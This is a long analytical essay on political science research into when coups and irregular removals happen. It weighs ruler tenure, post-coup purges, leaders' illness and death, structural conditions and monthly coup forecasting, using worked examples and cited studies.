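Svolik's argument implies that allies should attempt fewer coups against an established ruler and that those attempts should fail more often. Either effect would reduce the number of removals, so a count of removals, which leaves out failed attempts, can't show whether both occur.

### How an average can fall although no ruler becomes safer

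Suppose that half of all new rulers face a 40% risk each year of losing power and the other half face a 5% risk. The first group might govern countries with divided armies, and the second might have inherited loyal ones. Each ruler's risk stays the same over time. The table shows what happens to 100 rulers of each kind.

| Year in office | High-risk rulers left at the start | Low-risk rulers left at the start | Average risk that year |
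|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 60 | 95 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 36 | 90 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 13 | 81 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 63 | 5.6% |

The average falls by three quarters in ten years only because the vulnerable rulers have gone. A researcher who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that rulers consolidate their power. Francois and colleagues found a less steep fall among African leaders, so a less extreme mixture of safe and unsafe rulers could produce the entire curve they found.

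Statisticians have long known about this effect, and Francois and colleagues estimated ministers' risks separately for each country to reduce it. Mixing groups with different constant risks can only make the average risk fall over time, so it can't explain why the risk to ministers rises. This makes their finding about ministers more secure than the finding about leaders.

The same reasoning makes the flat trend in irregular removals stronger evidence against Svolik's view. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith adjust for income, age and several other differences, but rulers surely also differ in unmeasured ways, such as political skill. Those differences should pull the estimate of *p* down. If it is still close to 1, the risk to a typical individual ruler may be constant or even rising.

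One remedy is to compare rulers of the same country with each other. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) does this by including a separate constant for each country. It uses Powell and Thyne's list, so it counts failed attempts as well as successful coups. The constants remove lasting differences between countries such as Bolivia and Sweden, but not differences between one Bolivian president and the next.

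Their yearly data can also leave out a new ruler's first months, which matter most to this view. In a year when the leader changes, they record the tenure of whoever was in office on 1 January. If a president takes over in March and officers attempt a coup in October, they count the attempt under the predecessor's tenure.

### The lull after a successful coup

Koga argues that a ruler who has just taken power by a coup is unusually safe from another coup for a while, contrary to the idea that every new ruler starts out weak.

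Her argument starts from the same coordination problem that makes election results useful to plotters. A successful coup shows everyone that enough of the army was willing to back the new ruler, or at least not to resist. Officers who dislike the result then have reason to think they are outnumbered. This protection is temporary because the information becomes outdated as loyalties shift.

The new ruler knows this too, and has to decide whether to purge army rivals while they are weak. Purges can cause the coups they are supposed to prevent. President Obote of Uganda tried to sideline his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 and lost power to him within hours. Mauritania's army staged a coup in August 2008 just after the government announced the dismissal of four senior officers.

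Koga models the decision as a two-period game. The chance that a coup would succeed in the first period is set outside the players' control, and the ruler then chooses how much effort to put into weakening rivals before the second. The table illustrates this choice with invented numbers. It assumes that a purge always provokes an immediate coup attempt, that without a purge nobody attempts a coup until next year, and that a purge halves next year's risk.

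| | Chance a coup would succeed now | Next year's risk without a purge | Ruler survives both years with a purge | Ruler survives both years without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals always strong | 40% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Rivals briefly weak | 10% | 40% | 72% | 60% |
| Rivals always weak | 10% | 10% | 86% | 90% |

The ruler should purge only in the middle row. When rivals are strong, a purge is too dangerous, and when they are permanently weak, it gains the ruler little. A purge also weakens the military, since it often replaces competent officers with merely loyal ones.

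This result conflicts with the common assumption that rulers purge when they feel most threatened. It also fills what Koga sees as a gap in Svolik's account. Svolik's model explains why a ruler whose allies are already too weak to resist can keep taking power. It explains less clearly how a ruler who still faces strong allies can begin to do so, if the early moves are as public as most purges.

To test the argument, Koga collected data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. She reports that rulers who took power in a coup were temporarily less likely to be overthrown by another, and temporarily more likely to purge the army. The same was true of rulers who survived a failed coup. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin also find that dictators concentrate power rapidly after defeating a coup, in a sudden jump rather than the step-by-step process Svolik describes.

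Purges after a failed coup are weaker evidence than purges after a successful one. A ruler who survives a coup attempt will usually arrest the officers who took part, whether or not it is a good time to take on other rivals. After a successful coup, the new ruler has no defeated plotters to punish, although many officers may have been loyal to the old government.

The claim of a lull and the familiar finding that coups breed coups, meaning that a country with a recent coup is more likely than others to have another, can both be true. The lull is a fall from a country's own usual risk, while the other finding compares that country with others. If a country normally has a 10% yearly risk of a coup, and a coup halves that risk for a year, its new ruler faces a 5% risk. That is low for the country but still more than twice the risk in a country that normally has a 2% risk.

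A lull does not rule out another coup. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, and other officers overthrew him eight months later.

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that rulers installed by a coup lose power sooner than those who illegally stay on past the end of a term. This doesn't show that the first months after a coup are especially dangerous, because a ruler can overstay only after lasting a whole term, by which time many weaker rulers have already fallen. The table of high-risk and low-risk rulers has the same problem.

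If Koga is right, the hazard for rulers who took power by force should begin low, rise as the lull wears off, and perhaps fall later if the purges worked. A Weibull model can't represent a hazard that rises and then falls, because its hazard can only rise, only fall or stay level. It may show such a curve as nearly flat, which could be one reason why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith get a *p* close to 1 for irregular removals in the smallest coalitions. A better test would estimate the risk month by month, without assuming its shape, and would separate rulers who came in by a coup from those who won an election or inherited office. Svolik's model implies a high initial risk for both groups, while Koga's implies it only for rulers who were elected or inherited office.

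### A late challenge in Niger

On 29 August 2026, just over three years after General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in Niger in a July 2023 coup, soldiers fought his forces across the capital in what looked like an attempt to overthrow him. By most outward signs, his power was already settled. In 2025 he had become transitional president for a period that runs until at least 2030, and his government had dissolved all political parties. Officers with personal ties to him had risen to sensitive posts.

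Time in office had not removed the soldiers' grievances. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that a failing war against jihadist groups had turned junior officers and frontline troops against the junta. Tchiani had justified his coup by pointing to the previous government's failure in the same war, but the war then got worse. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over supplies and living conditions, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

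Soldiers such as a lieutenant on the front line were never part of the ruling coalition in Svolik's model, which consists of allies who share power with the ruler and can lose their share. A ruler may become safe from fellow generals, through the process Svolik describes, while becoming less safe from the ranks below them. This second danger may grow the longer a junta fails to deliver what it promised, which would help keep the overall risk flat.

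The attempt's failure also fits Svolik's view. The presidential guard fought for Tchiani but may not have been enough on its own, since the rebels outnumbered the guardsmen sent against them and held out at the air base for hours. According to analysts quoted by ABC News, the rebels gave way only after Russia's Africa Corps, which has an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in the country, attacked from the ground and the air. Tchiani's survival is therefore weaker evidence of his hold on his own army than it would be if loyal Nigerien troops had won alone.

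A single case can't decide between these explanations, and data on irregular removals won't include this one because Tchiani stayed in power. In a list of coup attempts, it would fall in the fourth year of his rule, well after he could be called a new ruler. Koga, like Timoneda and colleagues, would expect him to carry out a rapid purge next, extending beyond the dozens of soldiers his forces killed or arrested that weekend to officers who had no part in the fighting.

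## The view that loyalty fails when a ruler is expected to go

Time in office and purges may protect a ruler from rivals, but every ruler grows old. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and ruling party for 37 years, even as the economy collapsed. The army removed him in November 2017, when he was 93. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his removal to his declining health and to fears that his wife would succeed him.

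On this view, generals and officials support a ruler because of what they expect to receive. A ruler who will soon die can't promise them anything, so a coup becomes more likely before the ruler dies.

### What keeps supporters loyal

In *Political Succession*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) set out the full mathematical model behind this view, as part of what they call selectorate theory. The selectorate, *S*, is the wider pool from which a winning coalition, *W*, can be drawn. In a monarchy, *S* may be only the royal family. Where all adults can vote, *S* is every adult, even if the elections are rigged and the ruler depends on only a few hundred people.

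Rulers reward supporters with public goods, such as roads, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as money or import licences, which go only to the coalition. A ruler who needs few supporters can afford to make each of them rich, so a supporter who loses a place in a small coalition loses a great deal.

A challenger can offer these supporters a lot now but can't credibly promise to keep them on later. New rulers usually replace some of the people who helped them into power with others they trust more. In the simplest version of the model, a supporter who changes sides has a *W*/*S* chance of keeping a place. An established ruler has already made these replacements, and the remaining supporters can expect to stay for as long as the ruler lives.

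Let *h* be the chance that the ruler survives the coming period. If the ruler survives, the supporter keeps the place. If the ruler dies, the successor chooses a new coalition, and the supporter has the same chance as under a challenger. A loyal supporter's chance of staying is therefore

*h* + (1 − *h*)*W*/*S*

Subtracting *W*/*S*, the chance under a challenger, gives the ruler's advantage:

*h*(1 − *W*/*S*)

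The table shows this for a country where *W*/*S* is 0.1. The last column uses invented figures, in which a lasting place in the coalition is worth 10 units to a supporter and a challenger can offer 12 units today, everything the state has to spend. The ruler must then pay 12 units minus ten times the advantage.

| Chance the ruler survives (*h*) | Chance of keeping a place under the ruler | Chance under a challenger | Ruler's advantage | Least the ruler must pay today |
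|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 11.1 |

The healthy ruler has 9 units left over to spend on palaces or on keeping supporters happy after a lost war. The dying ruler has 0.9, and so could be overthrown after a much smaller setback. Rulers therefore try to hide their illnesses, because supporters who don't know still behave as if *h* were close to 1.

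The ruler's advantage shrinks to zero as *h* falls, but it never becomes negative. When a ruler is certain to die, a supporter has the same chance of a place, *W*/*S*, whether they join a challenger now or wait for the death. This simple version also leaves out the penalty for a failed coup. An officer who considered that penalty would usually prefer to wait.

The model therefore explains why nobody defends a dying ruler better than it explains why anyone attacks one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that supporters of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 stood aside and let crowds bring down their sick rulers. A coup also needs someone with more to gain than an ordinary supporter, such as a general who wants the top job and fears that a rival will get it after the ruler dies.

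*Alternation through Death* (2018), which covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, reports that dictators face fewer violent rebellions as they get older, while age makes no such difference in democracies. Its explanation is that opponents of an old dictator don't have long to wait. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, by contrast, found that the risk of irregular removal rises with a ruler's age. Both results could be right, because insiders can lose their positions when a new ruler reshuffles the coalition, while rebels outside the government have no position to lose.

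Tanaka (2018), in *Aging gracefully?*, also starts from the idea that insiders expect to gain less from supporting a dictator as he ages. He argues that older dictators are more likely to hold competitive elections, to reduce the uncertainty this creates. If so, some coups around elections may result from the ruler's age, which led to both the election and the plot.

### Judging a ruler's health from obituaries

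Because researchers cannot know what a dictator's generals believed about his health in a given year, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worked backwards from how and when each ruler died. They used software to search obituaries for the cause of death of every leader who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, then checked many cases by hand.

They found 1,048 such leaders and classed 446 of the deaths as chronic, meaning they followed a long illness, such as cancer, that close colleagues would probably have noticed. Another 122 were acute, such as deaths from a sudden infection. In about 200 cases the obituaries listed only a heart attack, a stroke or "natural causes", with too little detail to show whether the leader had been ill for long.

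The measure of how close a ruler was to death is

1 / (1 + years until death)

The score equals 1 in the year of a ruler's death, 1/2 in the year before and 1/3 in the year before that. It is zero if death was more than five years away. For example, the Shah fell in 1979 and died of cancer in 1980, so his score for 1979 is 1/2.

His case also shows the method's main weakness. The Shah's doctors found his cancer in 1974, but very few people knew about it before he fell. The soldiers who stopped defending him in early 1979 can't have been reacting to a diagnosis they had never heard of, yet the coding treats his fall as that of a visibly dying ruler.

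The opposite error occurs when a false rumour that the president has cancer sets off a coup. If the president then lives for another 20 years, the data record the overthrow of a healthy ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also treat every ruler who was killed as healthy, because nobody can know when that person would have died naturally, and this probably hides some cases of real illness. Their data extend Archigos, a dataset of leaders in which about a fifth of those who lost power irregularly were killed within a year, according to *Introducing Archigos* by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza. Both errors would tend to make illness look less dangerous than it is.

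Losing power may itself shorten a ruler's life, through prison, poor medical care or exile. An early death caused by an overthrow could then be mistaken for an expected death that led to it. This seems less likely for cancer than for a heart attack.

### How much the risk rises

Domestic rivals are nearly four times as likely to remove a ruler who will die of chronic illness that year as they are to remove a healthy one, and almost twice as likely to remove one who will die of it the following year. Death in office doesn't count as removal, so the deaths themselves do not produce this result.

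The table separates the two kinds of removal. Each figure is the risk of removal in the year of a leader's death compared with a healthy leader's risk. The figures are calculated from the published estimates, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| | Chronic illness | Other natural deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Any removal by domestic rivals | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.3) | 2.6 (1.4 to 4.8) |
| Regular removal | 2.9 (1.5 to 5.6) | 1.1 (0.4 to 2.8) |
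| Irregular removal | 2.8 (0.9 to 8.9) | 2.7 (0.8 to 8.6) |

The increase in irregular removals after chronic illness is about as large as the increase in regular ones, but the estimate is based on only 186 irregular removals of any kind and just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The data are consistent with both no increase in risk and a ninefold increase. Irregular removals include revolts as well as coups, so the result for coups alone is even less certain.

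Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that the effect on irregular removal becomes highly significant when they leave out rulers who had already passed normal life expectancy. This is plausible, since supporters learn less from the illness of a ruler whom they already expect to die soon. The finding would be more convincing if they had predicted it before seeing that the main result fell short of significance.

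If loyalty fails because insiders see the end coming, a long illness should be more dangerous to a ruler than a sudden one. Regular removals fit this prediction well, but the risk of irregular removal is almost the same whether the ruler died of a chronic illness or of something else. Some of the deaths attributed to other causes may have followed long illnesses that were left out of the obituaries. Violent overthrow may also have hastened some of those deaths. With such wide margins of error, chance could explain the pattern too.

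Part of the rise in regular removals has a simpler explanation. Goemans and colleagues list 60 leaders who retired due to ill health between 1875 and 2004, and 184 who died naturally in office. They keep retirements separate from other regular exits, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith combine the two. A prime minister who resigns for cancer treatment therefore seems to count as removed, even if nobody was disloyal.

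In an appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith repeat the analysis with a broader definition of illness, a different measure of political institutions and another statistical model. They also repeat it without leaders in their final permitted term. In most versions, chronic illness still raises the risk of removal to about three to four times the normal level. These checks all combine regular and irregular removals, so they don't strengthen the finding about irregular removals.

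The theory also implies that illness should matter most where the coalition is small, because supporters there have the most to lose. The 2018 estimates show no clear difference between small and large coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied the question again in 2022, using data on coup attempts in 162 countries. They counted a ruler as sick if the ruler went on to die of a chronic disease within five years.

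Their estimates imply that a sick ruler raises the yearly chance of a coup attempt by about six percentage points in countries near the middle of the coalition scale, a large effect for such a rare event. At the very bottom of the scale, where the theory predicts the greatest danger, the estimated chance is about nine points lower for sick rulers than for healthy ones, though this difference is only weakly significant.

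Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that coups should be hard to predict, because rulers can see danger coming and act first, for example by purging disloyal officers. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A coup against a sick ruler would support the theory, and the absence of a coup could mean the ruler had prevented one. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to know whether sick rulers with the smallest coalitions purge more.

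Another possible explanation is how they measured coalitions in 2022. Their new scale gives low scores to countries where power passes within a family, an army or a single party. Supporters there may already have a good idea who will rule next and expect to keep their places.

### Whether sick rulers fall because they govern badly

A dying ruler may also govern badly. In a series of case studies, the political scientist Robert Robins and the psychiatrist Jerrold Post described how illness, and the effort to conceal it, damaged national leaders' decisions. Colleagues might then remove a sick ruler because policy was failing, without considering who would reward them next year.

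Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with economic growth. Growth should fall as sick rulers approach death if they govern badly, but hold steady or rise if they have to spend more to keep their supporters. Comparing each of 166 countries with itself over time, they found that growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a ruler died of chronic illness. Deaths from other natural causes made no clear difference to growth.

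This counts against the idea that illness brings down rulers by ruining the economy. The evidence for their own explanation is weaker. Paying a few generals more doesn't obviously make a country grow faster, although their explanation also has sick rulers loosening political controls, which might increase growth.

Yearly data also make it hard to attribute growth to the right ruler. If a ruler dies in March, most of that year's growth happens under the successor. Jones and Olken (2004), who used deaths in office to study whether individual leaders affect their economies, found that growth tends to improve after an autocrat dies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith adjust for changes of leader, but they use one average adjustment for all of them, and growth usually falls in a year when the leader changes. If growth instead rose after a sick ruler died, the ruler's last year could look better than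 it was.

Growth figures also wouldn't show one kind of bad government, which is poor supervision of the army. A ruler who is in hospital can't watch the army closely, meet commanders or notice that two of them have begun to dine together. In Finer's terms, illness would then give officers an opportunity, whereas in the loyalty model it changes their disposition. The two explanations make different predictions about a ruler who is dying but still alert enough to supervise the army. Supporters should desert such a ruler if they care about future rewards, but the ruler should be fairly safe if opportunity is what matters.

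Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika fits neither explanation easily. He had a serious stroke in 2013 and rarely appeared in public afterwards, but the people around him kept him in office for six more years and had him re-elected in 2014. The army forced him out in April 2019 only after weeks of mass protests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count this as a case of insiders sacrificing a ruler to end a revolt, but his illness alone hadn't been enough to make them act.

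### When the ruler dies first

In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) find that a dictator's death is not usually a dangerous moment, which is surprising if supporters fear a reshuffle so much. They compared all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 with autocrats who lost power in other ways. They summarize the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016).

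| | After a death in office | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Uzbekistan is the main example. President Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after 25 years in power and weeks of rumours about his health. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have succeeded him, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead. Nobody in the government openly resisted.

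Comparing death in office with other exits exaggerates the difference. The other exits include coups, so the 32% includes cases in which the coup was the exit. Regimes also often end in the same event that removes the ruler, such as a revolution.

To tell whether a ruler's death makes a coup more likely, we need to compare the year of the death with an ordinary year in the same country. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz don't report that comparison in their summary, but the 2018 data provide a rough guide. Outside the countries with the largest coalitions, there were 186 irregular removals in 6,235 yearly observations, or about 3% a year. A 6% chance of a coup in the year of a ruler's death is about twice that rate. The two figures come from different samples and measure slightly different events, so the ratio could easily be wrong.

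The 6% also represents only about five coups, so the true figure could be anywhere between 3% and 14%. If Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted calendar years, it also understates the yearly risk, because after a ruler died in November, only coups in the next few weeks would be counted. Their evidence shows that most regimes survive a ruler's death, but it doesn't show whether the risk of a coup rises briefly afterwards.

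### How far loyal coalitions explain the calm

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer an explanation that could reconcile their findings with the loyalty model. A ruler who dies in office has avoided being overthrown. Michigan State University's *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) quotes their inference that such rulers leave behind people who support the existing system and the benefits it gives them. Those people have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. Rulers with less loyal supporters lost power earlier and so aren't among the 79.

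In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz named Zimbabwe as a country at higher risk of instability if Robert Mugabe died in office. The army overthrew him a year later, and he died in 2019. He would therefore be left out of a study of deaths in office but included in a study of how illness affects removal.

The 2018 estimates allow a rough check of how much of this sorting happens during a ruler's final illness. If 100 healthy rulers each face the normal 3% yearly risk of irregular removal, about 9 fall within three years. If the same 100 rulers are in the last three years before death from a chronic illness, the estimates imply that about 16 fall, or about 7 more because of illness.

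The other 84 die in office or leave peacefully. If all of them died in office and 6% of the deaths led to coups, there would be about five coups. Even if the seven extra rulers had also stayed until they died, and a coup had followed every one of those deaths, there would be only 12 coups after 91 deaths, or 13%. So the last illness doesn't remove enough rulers to explain why most successions are calm, unless its true effect is near the top of the very wide margin of error.

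A better explanation is that most rulers with unreliable supporters had probably fallen long before they became ill, so those who remained mostly had reliable ones. Autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways.

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) gives more recent figures for 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death was the most common way to leave office, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups only 10%. Among long-serving rulers aged 65 or over who had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office. These are shares of all exits, so they partly reflect older people's higher risk of death, and they don't show that the risk of a coup in any given year was low.

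Even so, sorting can't remove the whole conflict, because the two pairs of researchers disagree about what happens to supporters after a death. In the loyalty model, a successor keeps each of them with a probability of only *W*/*S*. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think supporters can protect themselves by choosing a successor together. Call the chance that this successor keeps a given supporter *k*. The dying ruler's advantage over a challenger then becomes

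*h* + (1 − *h*)*k* − *W*/*S*

With *W*/*S* and *h* both at 0.1, the original model gives an advantage of 0.09. If *k* is 0.8, the advantage is 0.72, close to the 0.90 for a healthy ruler. Supporters who trust one another to arrange the succession have little reason to desert a dying ruler or to fight after the ruler's death. A high *k* would explain both the calm successions and why Bouteflika's circle was content to keep him. Where *k* is low, both the ruler's last illness and the months after the death should be dangerous.

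Supporters may overestimate *k*, though. Uzbekistan's succession was smooth, but in January 2018 Mirziyoyev dismissed Rustam Inoyatov, who had run the security service for more than 20 years. The loyalty model predicts this kind of reshuffle, but it happened only once the new president was strong enough to carry it out.

Differences between regimes offer some support for this idea. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22% of highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army, collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. Frantz similarly said in a 2023 interview with Meduza, *A very grim portrait*, that about 80% of personal dictatorships survive. A party gives supporters somewhere to negotiate and some assurance that the bargain will last, so *k* should be higher where one exists.

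Guinea had neither a strong party nor a reliable army when President Lansana Conté died in December 2008. He had ruled for 24 years and had been visibly ill for several of them. According to the loyalty model, his officers should have been most tempted to act while he was dying. They waited until he was dead, and within hours of the news a group of them announced on the radio that they had taken power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, think that earlier unrest contributed to the trouble. Soldiers had mutinied over pay that May.

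## The view that timing matters less than lasting conditions

Lansana Conté's death explains the timing of Guinea's 2008 coup, but not why Guinea had one. The country was poor, and Conté had taken power in a coup in 1984, days after the previous president died. When two Danish prime ministers died in office, in 1955 and 1960, their party chose successors and no coup followed.

Some researchers conclude from contrasts like this that lasting conditions determine which countries have coups, and that rulers' deaths and elections determine at most the month in which a coup happens. The conditions they name most often are poverty, a recent coup, slow growth and the type of regime.

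### The coup trap

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) compared 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that poverty was the common factor in coups. The Globalist cites an estimate from "one classic study" that each doubling of income per head cuts the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. A country eight times as rich as another is three doublings ahead, so its risk would be between about a fifth and a thirty-seventh of the poorer country's. Even the smaller gap is about as large as a fivefold rise in risk around an election, and it lasts for decades.

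The trap is that one coup makes another more likely. Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups affected income growth, so the trap doesn't depend on coups making a country poorer. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, from the London School of Economics, describes a newer model by students there that covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. In that model, a coup in the past five years is associated with about ten percentage points of extra risk. If this is a yearly figure, a country that would normally face a 3% risk faces 13% instead, and its chance of another coup within five years rises from 14% to 50%.

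Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, explain how such conditions could affect a plotter's decision. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds, *B* the payoff if it does and *C* the (negative) payoff if it fails. Plotters act when

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*

is worth more to them than leaving things as they are. Insecure property rights raise *B*, because whoever controls the state can take more. Weak institutions raise *p*, because fewer people can organise resistance. A recent coup also raises *p*, by showing officers that others will join.

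However, the same lasting weakness could produce all the coups in a country without one coup causing the next. The coup trap, in which one coup makes another more likely, is also partly a claim about timing rather than lasting conditions, because the effect of a coup fades.

### What survives three million regressions

Researchers can often get the result they expect by choosing which factors to control for. Gassebner and colleagues addressed this with extreme bounds analysis, which repeats a regression with many combinations of controls to see which results hold. They used monthly data on coup attempts in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

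They collected 66 possible predictors from 42 earlier studies. They included seven in every regression because at least a dozen studies had used them: income, growth, democracy, any previous coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. They tested each of the other 59 with every possible combination of up to three of the remaining 58, which took about 32,000 regressions per predictor. A predictor passed if at least 90% of its estimated effects, allowing for their margins of error, lay on the same side of zero.

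They did this twice, first comparing countries within a region and then comparing each country with itself over time. The table shows the share of regressions in which each predictor was statistically significant, and whether the predictor passed.

| Predictor | Countries in the same region | Same country over time |
|---|---|---|
| Any previous coup | 99%, passed | 73%, failed |
| Government crises | 98%, passed | 97%, passed |
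| Economic growth | 79%, passed | 69%, passed |
| Income per head | 22%, failed | 38%, failed |
| Democracy | 1%, failed | 20%, failed |
| Age of the regime | 1%, failed | 58%, passed |

These results only partly support the structural view. Slow growth and past coups pass Gassebner and colleagues' test, but poverty and regime type, two of the view's main conditions, fail it. The poverty result may differ from Londregan and Poole's because they studied coups that overthrew governments, while Gassebner and colleagues included failed attempts. Chin and colleagues' finding that poverty predicts only regime-changing coups also suggests that the result depends on which coups are counted. And if poverty caused a country's earlier coups, controlling for those coups hides part of poverty's effect. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a predictor can fail their test and still matter.

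Whether a country has had a previous coup fails the second comparison because the answer stays "yes" after the first coup, so it can't explain why some later years are more dangerous than others. Government crises do well in both comparisons, but the data give only the year of each crisis, so some may have followed the coup attempt.

The 66 predictors didn't include a ruler's tenure or elections, so the analysis can't show that either is unimportant. The closest predictor was the regime's age. A country's risk was slightly higher when its regime was older than when it was younger, the opposite of what the view about new rulers would suggest. But a regime can outlast many rulers, so a country with a new president can still have an old regime.

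Gassebner and colleagues' summary of earlier studies gives more support to the view that timing matters. In a monthly analysis from 2016, the political scientist Curtis Bell found fewer coup attempts against rulers who had been in office longer. Desha Girod's 2015 result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Wig and Rød found that coup attempts were linked to weak election results and were more common after post-election riots or protests. A country's first competitive election made no statistically significant difference.

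Timing also affected how Gassebner and colleagues coded democracy. Fiji held an election in April 1987 that replaced a government led by indigenous politicians, and coups followed in May and October. Yearly data would have matched both coups to the regime in place at the end of 1986. They recoded every year with a coup to avoid such mismatches and because they expected newly installed regimes to be more vulnerable.

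### Forecasting by the month

If lasting conditions matter most, forecasters should be able to identify the countries at risk but struggle to predict the month of a coup. Predictive Heuristics, the blog of the forecasters Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, describes this pattern in models of civil war and coups. The models easily distinguish Denmark from Mauritania, but they can't predict when a civil war or coup in Mauritania will start, and they do worse over shorter periods. Income per head barely changes from month to month, so it can't predict the month in which one will start.

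Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, built this distinction into a model. It predicts irregular leadership changes, in which a ruler gains or loses power outside the rules. Classic military coups made up about 35% of them. One equation estimates whether a country is at risk at all, and another estimates when a change will come if it is:

monthly risk = chance of being at risk × hazard if at risk

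For example, if the hazard is 1%, the monthly risk is 0.9% for a country that is 90% likely to be at risk and 0.01% for a country that is 1% likely to be at risk.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of such a model, because predicting "no change" for every country in every month would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every change. A better measure is how often the model gives a higher risk to a month with a change than to a month without one. It did so 84% of the time in the months that Beger and colleagues had kept aside for testing, compared with 50% for guessing.

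The model's users also have to choose the level of risk that triggers an alarm. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The last two rows use only the test period, and their false-alarm figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Forecast | Alarm threshold | Changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 2001–2014 | 0.43% | 22 of 44 | 2,199 |
| Monthly, 2001–2014 | 1.6% | 4 of 44 | 77 |
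| Monthly, test period | 1.6% | 2 of 8 | 25 |
| Yearly, test period | 7.6% | 4 of 8 | 5 |

The first two rows overstate the model's accuracy because they include months used to build it. Even so, 99 out of 100 alarms at the lower threshold were false. Of the 77 false alarms at the higher threshold, 38 came within six months of a real change, so the model was often right about the country but wrong about the month. The yearly forecasts did much better, but they combine monthly predictions that were updated during the year, which makes them easier than forecasts issued in January.

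Timing variables added little to the forecasts of Beger and colleagues, who combined seven smaller models, each on a different theme, and gave more weight to those whose predictions were accurate and distinctive. The model that included a ruler's months in power got a weight of 0.6%. Three of the others included the time until the next election, which was not statistically significant in any of them.

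But this wasn't a fair test of windows of higher risk. Beger and colleagues put tenure and elections in the equation for whether a country was at risk at all, which they had designed for conditions that change slowly. The equation for timing used faster-changing signals such as protests, conflict inside the government and inflation. An election that raised the risk for three months would have fitted better in the timing equation. The data also leave out a relevant coup, because the source data did not class it as irregular. When Togo's president died in 2005, the army installed his son before the legal successor could return to the country.

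The forecasts for individual countries were low even when the model correctly ranked a country among those most at risk. For April to September 2014, the model gave Thailand a 6% risk, the fifth highest in the world, and the Thai army took power that May. For the first half of 2015, according to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), the highest forecast risk was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. Yemen was not in the top seven, although Houthi rebels drove its president out of the capital in those months.

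Ward and Beger's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (2017) forecasts only coup attempts and uses the ruler's tenure as one input. Burundi had the highest forecast risk, at 12% for the whole year. Their later forecasts for 2020 also drew on a dataset of rulers and elections. Predictive Heuristics reports a test of that method on 2010 to 2019, when 1.2% of country-years had a coup attempt. Its precision, averaged over different thresholds, was 4.7%. That is about four times better than guessing, but around 95 of every 100 alarms were still false.

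*Predicting Regime Change*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, lists election schedules, the age of the regime, and the ruler's age and military background among the inputs to CoupCast's monthly forecasts. CoupCast predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, but two successes are weak evidence of accuracy without a count of its false alarms. The head of One Earth Future, the charity that ran CoupCast until 2021, came to doubt that its predictions could affect policy. Its public estimates stop in August 2021, and its new team planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

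The LSE students also concluded that a model can flag countries at risk but can't predict exact timing. They found that growth and poverty were weak predictors on their own, and that the army's influence in government was by far the strongest. They suggest comparing a country's risk with its own average, which is close to the idea of a window. Their example is Haiti in 2024. Shortly before what they call a coup, its risk was moderate but unusually high for Haiti. But armed gangs did most to force out the prime minister, so the event would not meet Powell and Thyne's definition.

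Human forecasters face the same difficulty. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa in the next six months?*, 95 people gave a final forecast of 28% for the entire continent. An elite army unit took power in Madagascar in October 2025.

### Why a real window gives a poor warning

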